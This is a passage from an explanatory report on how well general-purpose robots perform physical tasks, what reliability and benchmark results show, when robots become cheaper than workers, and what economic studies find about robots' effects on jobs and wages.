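| Deliver food | Pilot | High, but no figure | About 7 km/h on wheels |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | 95% | About a quarter of human speed |
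| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | A fifth of human speed for towels, a tenth or less for jeans |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | No full attempt; 100% for rigid connectors in easier positions | 27 seconds per connector |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | No full attempt | Not measured |

The warehouse result is the strongest for handling objects. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm, picks up anything from books to bags of sweets and signals for help when it can't handle an item. But it is fixed in place and works in an area without people. Its reliability figure comes from interviews with roboticists. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails ten times as often as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

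Cable insertion shows how much a grade depends on the exact task. The battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. But Rivière and Denain's task was to connect three kinds of cable inside a cramped computer case, and the computer then had to start. No robot had tried this. In the furniture task, the best robot positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

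Navigation is more advanced, largely because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Thousands of driverless trucks haul rock in mines, and autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan. But wheeled delivery robots still occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

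One of the longest runs was in laundry, where a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and succeeded 99.4% of the time. Rivière and Denain's estimate that it worked at about 60% of a person's speed seems too high. The robot averaged about one napkin every 102 seconds, so a person would have to take about a minute per napkin, and laundry workers are surely faster than that. The evidence for reliability is more convincing, since DYNA's robots have also folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers, with 99% passing a quality check.

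Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot two and a half times slower than a person would match an eight-hour shift. But they say robots are typically three to ten times slower, so 20 hours of robot work replaces only two to seven hours of a person's.

Four of the 14 tasks (29%) are in pilot or production use, and another three reached "validated in lab", which brings the total to 50%. These percentages don't measure the share of physical work robots can do, because Rivière and Denain didn't choose the tasks by how many hours people spend on them. Underwater inspection counts as much as warehouse picking, though only a few thousand Americans work as commercial divers. The 14 tasks also leave out nursing care and plumbing.

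Rivière and Denain looked for tasks that mattered economically and used skills with other applications. They also required enough demonstrations or deployments to assess each task. That requirement is sensible for a review, but it excludes work that nobody has tried to give to a robot, which probably includes a lot of the work robots are worst at.

### A 96% success rate on a car production line

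Robots have improved since February. In November 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the laboratory's most capable model of this type. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three of the results. Compared with the earlier model, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large improvements, but the robot still failed at sweeping nearly half the time, which few employers would accept from a cleaner.

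The same model also worked in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them, with a success rate of 96%. A second model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

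A trial on a working production line is better evidence than a laboratory video, but Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counted as one attempt. Suppose a container holds ten brackets. If the 96% refers to single brackets, about 66% of containers would be completely right (0.96 to the power of ten). If it refers to whole containers, the robot gets about 99.6% of brackets right.

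The same multiplication applies to any job with several steps. A robot that succeeds at each step with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps in a row with probability $p^n$, if failures are independent and the robot can't correct them. At 99% per step, it finishes a 20-step job 82% of the time, and at 95% per step, 36% of the time. If cleaning a hotel room took 20 steps, a robot with 99% reliability per step would leave two or three of its 14 rooms unfinished each day.

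Short, repetitive work has the same problem. A robot that handles one item every ten seconds does 360 an hour, so at 99% reliability it fails 3.6 times an hour. How much this matters depends on what happens after each failure. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that when warehouse picking robots from 2015 to 2022 failed and needed a person, workers often had to stop the line, and recovery took about six minutes on average. The last column below assumes that every failure causes such a stop.

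| Success per step or item | Chance of completing 20 steps | Failures per hour of running, at one item every 10 seconds | Share of time the line runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 18 | 35.7% |
| 99% | 82% | 3.6 | 73.5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.36 | 96.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.036 | 99.6% |

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that only 40% of failed picks needed a person. On that estimate, the line would run 87% of the time at 99% reliability. That may still be too little for a busy warehouse, and they report that some companies reached 99% reliability but couldn't make the robots profitable.

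The table understates how often robots that notice their mistakes would finish the job. If a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps notices each failure and retries once, it succeeds at 99.75% of steps and finishes the 20-step job 95% of the time instead of 36%. The ability to retry can therefore help more than better technique, though it works for a towel that slips off a rail but not for a glass that breaks. Failures also tend to cluster, for instance in a badly lit room, so at the same average reliability a robot finishes more jobs without any error, but a few go very badly.

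### The newest broad tests

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested nine language models on controlling a simulated humanoid. Every model could walk the robot to its destination, and most could play a tune on a toy piano. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

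The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Those three tasks and the walking task probably account for 40 of the 61 successes, which would leave 21 successes in 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, based the tasks on household and light industrial work and grouped them by skill, which makes it easy to see what a model is bad at. But all ten tasks count equally towards the total, even though far more people load dishwashers for a living than use an abacus.

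The test is stricter than most demonstrations about whether skills carry over to a new setting. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only its notes and code. Artificial Analysis then changed the room, the lighting, the layout and details such as the height of the shelf. The simulation may still be easier than a real kitchen, or it may make some objects unrealistically hard to hold.

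Real robots do worse on hard tasks. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, taking about 30 minutes for each success. On five older benchmarks that Playground follows, the best system now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% of the tasks three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

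Playground projects that the best system will complete nine in ten of those hardest tasks within a year if the recent pace continues, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The recent pace covers only three months, which is a short period to extrapolate from, and Playground sells evaluations to companies that make robot models. Even so, an estimate of what robots can do could go out of date within months. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported an 88% failure rate for household tasks from Stanford's AI Index in April, a figure that predates all the Astra models.

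Other tests give conflicting results on whether general-purpose models have overtaken those built for robots. Playground ranks two language models first and second. On RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, four slightly older language models beat specialised ones at following instructions and spatial understanding. But a specialised model called Paimon beat all four at handling tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. A benchmark with more instruction-following and fewer handling tasks would have favoured the language models.

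A model's score also depends on how it controls the robot. When Berman and colleagues had language models direct each movement of a simulated arm, the models completed 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a model already trained to move the arm. The trained model did better still without supervision, although the strongest language models helped with some tasks it couldn't do alone.

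*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models on tasks of their choice, and the results feed into a rating like those of chess players. Because developers don't know the tasks in advance, they can't easily train for them. But some teams reportedly volunteered as evaluators and then failed to complete their share of the comparisons. Such a rating also has the same limitation as an exposure index, because it ranks robot models without showing how much any of them can do.

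### Is the body or the intelligence holding robots back?

Researchers disagree about why robots fail at so many of these tasks. If the problem is mainly intelligence, better software could quickly expand the range of tasks existing machines can do. If it is mainly hardware, progress will depend on new hands and sensors, which take longer to develop and manufacture.

People who think robots are limited by intelligence rather than hardware point to teleoperation. A person controlling a robot with two simple grippers can fold clothes, load dishes and pack boxes, so the machine must be physically capable of these tasks. Software could also spread quickly. Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that language models running in data centres could control many kinds of robot without any change to the machines, but notes that these models are still slow and perform far worse than dedicated systems.

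The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has shown much general dexterity, and that today's humanoids won't learn it from their current training. Human dexterity depends on touch, and the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Most robots have nothing comparable, so the recordings they learn from leave out much of what a worker feels.

Physical Intelligence's results count against the strongest version of this view. The company's robots spread peanut butter and turned a key using only cameras, though Holson had expected both tasks to require a sense of force. A camera on the wrist can show the rubber fingers bending or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer the force from that. People with numb fingertips can also hold a full glass, though clumsily, and some people do farm work and weld with prosthetic hooks that give them almost no feeling.

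Recent benchmark results also support this. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but in the next three months the leading model's odds of outscoring a rival on them rose 21-fold. Robot hands can't have improved that much in three months, so most of the gain must have come from better control.

Brooks's argument is stronger when a camera can't see the point of contact, as when reaching for a connector at the back of a computer case or a phone in a pocket. Knuhtsen and colleagues put tasks that depend on force, including starting a screw on the right thread, at the highest of their five levels of autonomy. In July 2025, such tasks were still at the research stage. Factories can sometimes avoid the difficulty with a special tool, such as a screwdriver that measures resistance and stops when a screw goes in crooked, but a repairer who meets a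 different screw in every house would need many such tools.

The teleoperation argument also has a selection problem, because recordings of teleoperated robots show only tasks that operators chose to try. These are mostly light household and tabletop tasks, with little use of tools or force. The recordings show that the hardware is good enough for those tasks, but research groups collecting training data have little reason to attempt jobs at which an operator might fail, such as freeing a rusted valve under a sink.

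### A test on randomly chosen work

A representative test would start with a list of physical tasks and the hours people spend on each. Researchers would draw tasks at random in proportion to those hours, then choose ordinary workplaces at random for each task. A robot would try the task there, and people who know the work would judge the result. The share of tasks it completed would be an estimate of the share of hours of physical work that robots can do.

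The sample wouldn't need to be large. With 50 independent tasks, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether the answer is nearer to Anthropic's 74% or to the 24% that remains without purpose-built spaces. With 400 tasks, the margin would be 4 to 5 points. Either margin would be wider if many of the tasks came from the same few buildings.

Existing task lists have gaps and lack measured durations, so researchers could instead sample random moments of work. Industrial engineers have long done this through work sampling, in which an observer visits workers at random times and records what each is doing. Each activity, including waiting, walking and dealing with unusual problems, appears in proportion to the time it takes. A robot would then attempt the task the worker was doing at that moment, with the room left as it was.

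Organisers would have to decide how much preparation to allow. A new hotel cleaner gets at least a few days of training, so a robot should probably get some practice too, and the published results should state how long it practised. To learn how much purpose-built spaces help, researchers could repeat the test after letting engineers rearrange the workplace. They should also report speed, damage and all the time people spend helping or watching the robot, because a robot that an engineer has to watch all day saves little work.

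One attempt per task is enough to estimate a share, but it provides almost no information about reliability. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, researchers would need to see about 300 successes in a row. A robot cleaning 14 hotel rooms a day would have to work for about three weeks without a mistake. Researchers could run this test for a few of the most common tasks.

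The test could also help settle the dispute about hardware. A worker would do each task by hand, an operator would do it through the robot, and the robot would then try it alone. Suppose the workers complete 98 out of 100 tasks, the operators 60 and the robots 25. The difference in intelligence between the operators and the robots would explain the drop from 60 to 25. The drop from 98 to 60 would come from the robot's body and the operator's controls together, so it would be an upper estimate of how much the body matters. An AI might eventually use the same body better than the operators did.

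Some workplaces would refuse to let robots attempt the sampled tasks, and hospitals would be right to keep untested robots away from patients. Leaving those tasks out would overstate the share robots can do if they are harder than average. Researchers could report a range instead. If robots completed 30 of 100 sampled tasks and were not allowed to attempt another 15, the true figure for the sample would lie between 30% and 45%.

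The Remote Labor Index already does something similar for digital work. It gives AI agents projects that freelancers have done for pay, and evaluators compare the two sets of results. The projects are closer to ordinary work than puzzles written for a benchmark, but they come with a brief, the necessary files and a clear end point. Epoch AI similarly concludes that the tasks in tests of the economic value of digital work are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

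A physical version could use jobs that households post on odd-job websites, such as assembling a wardrobe or clearing a garage. Each job has a price and a customer who can judge the result, so this version would be much easier to organise than a national sample. However, it would miss most of a nurse's shift, because nobody advertises short tasks such as helping one patient out of bed while watching another.

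## For how much of this work would a robot be cheaper than a person?

Robots can do tasks that fill about a third of American working hours, but for nearly all of those tasks a worker costs less. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate. Even if the 0.3% figure is off by a factor of two or three, robots are still rarely cheaper today. The 40-year estimate is much less certain, because it assumes that new general-purpose robots will get cheaper as slowly as older robots did.

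### The cost of an hour's work

An employer comparing a robot with a worker needs to know what the robot costs for each hour of a worker's output. This is the robot's yearly cost divided by the number of human working hours it replaces in a year:

$$c = \frac{K/L + M + E + P}{h\,v\,q}$$

Here $K$ is the cost of buying the robot and integrating it, which means fitting it into the workplace, connecting it to other equipment and testing it. $L$ is its life in years, and $M$, $E$ and $P$ are the yearly costs of upkeep, energy and supervision. The robot runs for $h$ hours a year, and $v$ and $q$ are its speed and success rate relative to a worker's. $c$ is the cost per human-equivalent hour.

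Suppose a robot and its integration cost $250,000 and last seven years, and upkeep, including energy, costs $25,000 a year. The total is about $60,700 a year. Suppose also that the robot works at half human speed, never fails and needs no supervision. If it runs 5,000 hours a year, it replaces 2,500 hours of a person's work, at about $24 per hour replaced. If it runs 2,000 hours, or one full-time shift, it replaces only 1,000 hours, at about $61 per hour replaced.

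A worker who costs the employer $30 an hour is more expensive than the robot in the first case and half the price in the second. The robot breaks even at about 4,050 hours a year, just over two shifts. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Cost at 5,000 hours a year | Cost at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | $24 | $61 |
| The buyer borrows the $250,000 at 8% interest | $29 | $73 |
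| One person paid $30 an hour supervises ten robots | $30 | $67 |
| The robot fails at one task in ten | $27 | $67 |
| The robot works at full human speed | $12 | $30 |
| The machine and integration cost 70% less | $14 | $36 |

The failure row is optimistic because it includes only the cost of lost output. A failure that breaks a glass or stops a production line costs more.

Half human speed is a realistic, perhaps generous, assumption for today's humanoids. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its Walker S2 reaches 30% to 50% of human productivity, according to *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results*, an article from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe. At 30%, the robot in the example would cost $40 per human-equivalent hour even if it ran 5,000 hours a year.

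### How Anthropic arrived at 0.3%

According to 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, Anthropic's researchers compared costs in much the same way. They estimated the yearly cost of having robots do as much work as a person, including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Claude, which had rated what robots can do, also estimated the costs.

中村's 0.3% is a share of all working hours, so it amounts to about 0.9% of the hours that robots could technically work. In a country with about 160 million workers, that equals the work of roughly 480,000 people.

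최 names packing as a job where robots can compete with people on cost. Robots can do nearly all of a packer's tasks, so an employer who buys them has little left to pay a person to do. The work also stays in one place, and many warehouses have enough of it for two or three shifts. The United States has roughly 600,000 hand packers, close to 0.4% of its employees, so packing alone could account for most of the 0.3%.

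Automating a welder's whole job would cost about five times as much as employing the welder, because moving parts and checking joints require machines besides the welding robot. Each machine costs money all year, even if the job needs it for only an hour or two a day.

Suppose a welder spends 50% of the time welding, 30% moving parts and 20% inspecting. Each activity needs its own machine, which works at human speed and costs $60,000 a year, the same as the welder. A workshop with one welder would need three machines, at $180,000 a year, and each would be idle for at least half the day. A shipyard with ten welders could replace them at the same cost with ten machines, five for welding, three for moving parts and two for inspecting.

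Employers can also automate part of a job. The workshop could buy only the welding robot and keep the welder for everything else, perhaps taking on more orders to keep both busy. A welding robot may therefore be worth buying even if automating the whole job would cost five times a person's wage, and many factories already have one.

The 0.3% figure is sensitive to errors in Claude's cost estimates. 최 reports that if robot prices fell by another 20%, the share would rise to 0.8% of working hours. So if Claude has overestimated every robot's cost by a quarter, the correct figure today is already 0.8%. But for robots to be cheaper than people for 10% of work today, the estimates would have to be more than three times too high.

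### Computer vision had the same problem

Other researchers had already found that much feasible automation would cost more than it saved. In 2024, Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT published a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Thompson (2026), a co-author of the study, describes its results in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*. The team examined about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 US occupations and asked whether a firm would save money after paying to build, install and maintain a system for each. At the prices of the time, automation would have saved money only on tasks that accounted for 23% of the wages paid for visual work.

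The main reason was fixed cost. A vision system costs about the same to build whether it replaces an hour of one person's day or the shifts of a hundred people. Thompson's example is using cameras to check a bakery's ingredients for spoilage. This might save money in a factory that makes more than 70 million loaves a year, but not in a corner bakery.

If four bakers in a hypothetical bakery each spend 20 minutes a day on these checks and cost $30 an hour, the checks cost about $10,000 a year. A system costing $100,000 a year would lose money there even if it never made a mistake. In a factory with 100 times as much checking, the same system would save about $900,000 a year.

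The 23% is a share of wages for feasible tasks, so the closest robot figure is the 0.9% of feasible hours. The gap between them is plausible because once a developer has built a vision system, another bakery needs little more than cameras and a computer to use it, while a second robot costs nearly as much to build as the first. 中村 makes a similar point, that a supplier can copy software but has to build, install and maintain robots one at a time.

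### Where the 40 years comes from

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, according to 최. At that rate they would be 70% lower after 40 years (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30).

| Fall in robot prices | Years at 3% a year | Share of work for which robots are cost-competitive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 7 | 0.8% |
| 70% | 40 | 10% |

If the whole cost of using a robot falls at the same rate as its price, the last row covers work for which robots now cost up to 3.4 times as much as people. The work that robots can do today fills 34% of working hours, so for the other 24 percentage points they must cost more than 3.4 times as much. If prices fell by 3% a year, robots would take well over 40 years to become competitive for all of this work.

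中村 notes that the projections hold wages and the content of jobs fixed. Employers compare the cost of robots with the cost of workers, so rising wages have a similar effect to falling robot prices. If wages grew by 1% a year after inflation, and the 3% fall in robot prices is also after inflation, robots would reach the same cost relative to workers in about 30 years.

Employers seem to adopt more robots when wages rise. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) compared similar American manufacturing firms on either side of state borders from 1992 to 2021. They found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to its average.

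Improvements in speed could shorten the wait much more than falling prices. In the illustrative case, a software update that took the robot from half to full human speed would halve the cost per human-equivalent hour. Price declines of 3% a year would take about 23 years to do the same. A projection based only on prices leaves out gains in speed, unless the price figures already adjust for what the robots can do.

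Maintenance costs could make the wait longer, since robots may get cheaper while technicians do not. In the illustration, cutting the price of the machine and its integration by 70% lowers the total cost by only 41%, because maintenance stays at $25,000 a year.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of robot. The economist Adachi found that from 1992 to 2007 the cost of Japanese robots fell by between 0% and 150%, depending on the occupation whose tasks they did. A price can't fall by more than 100%, so these are presumably logarithmic changes, which would make the largest fall about 78% over the 15 years, or roughly 10% a year. At that rate, a 70% fall takes 12 years.

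### Are general-purpose robots getting cheaper faster?

Humanoid prices have fallen much faster than 3% a year. RethinkX's *how much will robots cost in the future* reports that a leading manufacturer charged an average of about $85,000 per robot in 2023 and around $25,000 by 2025. That is a fall of 71% in two years, about as much as Anthropic projects over 40 years. RethinkX is a think tank known for forecasting rapid disruption, but it also cites the bank Goldman Sachs, which reported that the cost of manufacturing humanoids fell by around 40% in one year.

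Some home robots are cheaper still. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning #14* lists a robot from Weave at $8,000 and 1X's humanoid Neo at $20,000. Tesla is aiming to sell its Optimus for $20,000 to $30,000.

Robots are likely to get cheaper still, because the unit cost of many manufactured products drops by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Factories have made several million conventional robots, so another doubling takes years. Far fewer humanoids have been made, so their total can double sooner. Live in the Future's *Labor & AI* reports that the Chinese company AGIBOT shipped 5,100 humanoids in 2025, or 39% of the world market, which implies that the whole industry shipped about 13,000.

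If costs fell by 20% each time the total number of robots ever made doubled, a 70% fall would take between five and six doublings, or about 44 times as many robots as the industry has made so far. For humanoids, starting from 20,000, that would be fewer than a million robots, which manufacturers could perhaps reach within a decade. For conventional robots, it would be well over 100 million.

But some of the recent fall in average prices may come from manufacturers adding smaller, simpler models, which lowers the average even if the older ones stay the same price. And a $20,000 humanoid doesn't make packing cheaper if it can't pack boxes reliably.

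The purchase price is also only part of what an employer pays for a robot. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) finds that published hourly costs include different expenses. The table adds the cost model that Agility Robotics published for its next humanoid when it filed for a merger.

| Estimate | Cost per hour the robot runs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roland Berger, a consultancy | $2 | Energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the machine |
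| Minevich's example of a $90,000 robot | About $12 | The machine over five years of 2,000 hours each, plus maintenance and other expenses |
| Agility, two shifts | About $20 | About $400,000 over five years |
| Early industrial deployments | Over $35 | Robots that work few hours and need a lot of supervision |
| Agility, one shift | About $40 | About $400,000 over five years |

Agility compares its robot with a worker who costs $30 an hour, and on that basis the robot becomes cheaper at about 2,700 hours of work a year. This assumes that the robot gets as much done in an hour as the worker does. JPMorgan estimates that matching one person currently takes about two humanoids. If that is true of Agility's robot, it breaks even at about 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours a day, every day. At 30% of human productivity, it would need about 8,900 hours, which is more than the 8,760 hours in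 a year.

The filing is useful because Agility has real customers. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine sites, roughly what 32 full-time workers do in a year. But the $400,000 figure is a projection for a robot the company is still introducing. In 2025, Agility had sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million.

The most optimistic forecasts assume that robots will hardly ever stop. RethinkX's *disruptive economics of humanoid robots* suggests about 7,000 productive hours a year, or 19 a day, and a lifetime cost of no more than $200,000. Over a five-year life, that would be less than $6 an hour, but with only one shift a day it would be $20. A large warehouse might have 19 hours of work a day for a robot, but most hotels want their rooms cleaned in the few hours between checkout and check-in.

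Integration may matter more than the price of the robot. Sartor and colleagues describe deployment cost, integration time and the skill needed to program robots as major barriers to adoption. General-purpose robots could reduce all three, because a robot that can learn a job from a few demonstrations needs less custom engineering. A similar change has happened in software, where Thompson points out that firms can start using a general-purpose language model for far less than it costs to build a custom vision system.

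Suppose that $100,000 of the $250,000 in the illustration is for the machine and $150,000 is for integration. Replacing the machine with a $20,000 humanoid that works equally well lowers the cost per human-equivalent hour from $24 to $20. Keeping the $100,000 machine but cutting integration to $20,000 lowers it to $17.

Robots could well become cheaper than people for 10% of work in much less than 40 years, but falling humanoid prices are weak evidence that they will. Stronger evidence would be a general-purpose robot that starts a new job after a day or two of setup, works at close to human speed and rarely needs help. According to 中村, Anthropic's study also includes a scenario with faster progress, so the 40-year figure is not meant as a firm prediction.

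Rental contracts let an employer avoid paying the full price upfront. Minevich recommends that robot companies go further and sell "Labor-as-a-Service", charging for completed work. The supplier would then lose money if the robot failed or stood idle, which would make the offer attractive to a firm that isn't convinced by a demonstration.

The supplier still has to recover the cost of the machine. In the illustration, it would have to charge at least $61 per human-equivalent hour if the robot worked only for one customer with 2,000 hours of work a year, or at least $24 if it found another 3,000 hours of work elsewhere. A robot that customers can set up quickly would be easier to share, for example between a toy warehouse before Christmas and a garden supplier in spring.

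Where wages are low, even a heavily used robot can cost more than the workers it replaces. Live in the Future cites Roland Berger's estimate that manufacturing labour in China costs $4 to $6 an hour. At $5, the robot in the illustration would have to run for about 24,000 hours a year to break even. Chinese firms can buy cheaper robots, but they also save less with each one.

### Safety, liability, customers and small orders

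Anthropic lists preferences and regulations among the further barriers to automation, and some of these barriers also raise costs. A robot strong enough to lift a pallet can injure someone, so factories often put it behind a fence or make it slow down when a person comes near. If the robot in the illustration had to work at a quarter of human speed instead of half, its cost would double to $49 per human-equivalent hour. Other rules can remove the savings altogether. If the law requires a driver in every truck, a self-driving system doesn't save the driver's wages.

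Liability is harder to price because serious accidents are rare. One injury claim of $1 million for every 100,000 hours of operation would add $10 to the cost of each hour. Agility's 65,000 hours are too few to show whether its robots will have accidents that often. It may also be unclear whether the employer, the manufacturer or the software supplier is responsible for an accident, and a small firm might want to avoid a lawsuit over it.

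Customers may refuse a robot that does the job well, or pay more for a person. A hotel that saved $10 a room with robots would lose money if enough guests went elsewhere. Preferences can also favour robots, since some patients might prefer a machine to a stranger for help with washing.

Robots cost more per item in small production runs because the setup cost is spread over fewer items. Suppose a technician who costs $60 an hour needs ten hours to set a robot up for a new cabinet design. The setup adds 10 cents to each cabinet in an order of 6,000 and $100 to each in an order of six. A joiner can start on the six cabinets after looking at a drawing, with almost no setup cost.

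## What has happened to jobs where robots were adopted?

Factories have used industrial robots for more than 60 years, so economists can study the effects on jobs. The results differ by country and by what the researchers compare. In the United States, employment and wages fell in areas with more robots relative to other areas. German areas with more robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many in services. In Spain and France, firms that bought robots added jobs, but part of that gain came from jobs lost at competitors that didn't buy them.

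### How economists compare places with and without robots

Most of this research relies on counts of industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, publishes by country and industry. The federation counts reprogrammable machines that move along at least three axes, in practice usually robot arms. Its definition leaves out driverless vehicles and the wheeled robots that carry shelves around warehouses.

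It is hard to work out what would have happened to jobs without the robots. A firm with a full order book may buy robots and hire people in the same year, so a simple comparison with firms that didn't buy robots would make it look as if the robots created the jobs. A factory that is losing orders to foreign competitors may buy robots to cut costs and still lay people off because of the lost orders. Wages also affect robot purchases, since American manufacturers bought more robots where the minimum wage rose.

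Economists who compare regions avoid part of this problem with a "shift-share" measure of how many robots an area is likely to have received:

$$E_c = \sum_i s_{c,i}\,\Delta r_i$$

Here $s_{c,i}$ is the share of area $c$'s workers who were in industry $i$ at the start, and $\Delta r_i$ is the rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry as a whole. Suppose car makers add 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A town where 30% of workers make cars has an exposure of 6 robots per thousand workers, and a town where 3% do has 0.6.

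The measure depends only on a town's earlier mix of industries and on a wider trend, not on a count of the town's robots, so one local factory's good or bad year has almost no effect on it. It can still mislead if car towns were going to decline for some other reason.

### Different results in America and Germany

In a 2018 study, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, or roughly 5% over the period. Robots also lowered prices. Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, but the share of work done by low-skilled workers fell.

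"Robots at Work" separates the effect of robots from the reasons firms buy them by calculating how much of each industry's work in 1980 was in occupations that robots later became able to do. This is an early kind of exposure score, and industries that scored higher did adopt more robots.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2020 study of the United States is the best-known evidence of job losses. They compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They measured industry trends in robot adoption using data from European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. Advances in robotics affect both continents, but a boom or slump in American manufacturing shouldn't change European firms' robot purchases.

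Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points nationally and wages by 0.42%. The population they studied had about 1,670 people for every 1,000 workers, and 0.2% of 1,670 is 3.3, so each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs. The area that received the robot lost about six jobs, but the national figure is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. The national figure is also less certain, because comparing areas can't detect an effect that all of them share, so they had to estimate it with an economic model.

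Car makers used nearly 40% of American robots, so the areas most exposed to robots included many car towns around the Great Lakes. Those towns had other problems, but the most exposed areas weren't doing worse than others before 1990, so an older decline is less likely to explain the result.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar method to study 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. They found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new jobs in services made up for the loss, so total employment did not fall. The robots eliminated 275,000 manufacturing jobs altogether, which was 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment over those years.

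Few of the German workers who already had factory jobs lost them because of robots, and many moved to different tasks at the same plant. Young people were harmed most, because factories hired fewer of them. German unions and works councils may have helped protect existing jobs, since they often accept slower wage growth in return for job security. Robots still harmed workers in Germany as well as in America, because the share of income going to workers fell in the exposed German areas too.

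### Why a firm can gain jobs while its region loses them

Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturing firms from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots produced 20% to 25% more within four years than they otherwise would have, and employed about 10% more people. Firms that didn't adopt robots lost many jobs. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to buy robots. Koch and colleagues adjusted for this, but such firms may also have had better prospects that no survey recorded.

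Employment can rise at firms that adopt robots while falling across the region. Suppose a region has three furniture factories with 100 workers each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and wins so many orders that it grows to 110 workers, even though each chair takes less labour. The other two lose those orders and shrink to 85 workers each, leaving the region with 20 fewer jobs.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Change |
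|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with robots | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Two factories without | 200 | 170 | −15% |
| Region | 300 | 280 | −7% |

A researcher who compares the first factory with the other two finds that its employment grew by 25 percentage points more. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the robots also caused the job losses at the other two factories. If those two competitors were in another region or country, the first factory's region would gain ten jobs and the losses would occur in the other.

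French data show the same pattern. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo identified 598 manufacturing firms, out of about 55,000, that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment, and they grew. But where firms employing an additional 20% of an industry's workers adopted robots, total employment in that industry fell by about 1.6%. Managers may be right that robots helped their own firm hire, but governments also need to know what happened to employment at its competitors.

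### Fifty years of exposed jobs

The studies above measure robots that firms bought. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff instead compared occupations by their exposure to robots. Anthropic reports that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in the more exposed occupations.

Anthropic's summary gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and it mentions no adjustment for trade, computers or other changes that affected the same jobs. In the United States, the kinds of workers who do exposed jobs also faced weaker unions, growing imports from China and rising demand for university graduates. Conventional machines replaced many of them too. A packing line without robots can eliminate packers' jobs, and packing would probably have a high exposure score whether robots or conventional machines replaced the packers.

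Michael Webb's study of patents helps with one of these problems by comparing occupations within the same industry. If imports shrink the whole furniture industry, they affect both its exposed and its unexposed workers. From 1980 to 2010, an occupation three-quarters of the way up Webb's robot ranking lost 9% to 18% of its share of industry employment, and 8% to 14% of its wages, relative to one a quarter of the way up. But this comparison doesn't remove the effects of computers, conventional machines, or imports that replace only the assembly work.

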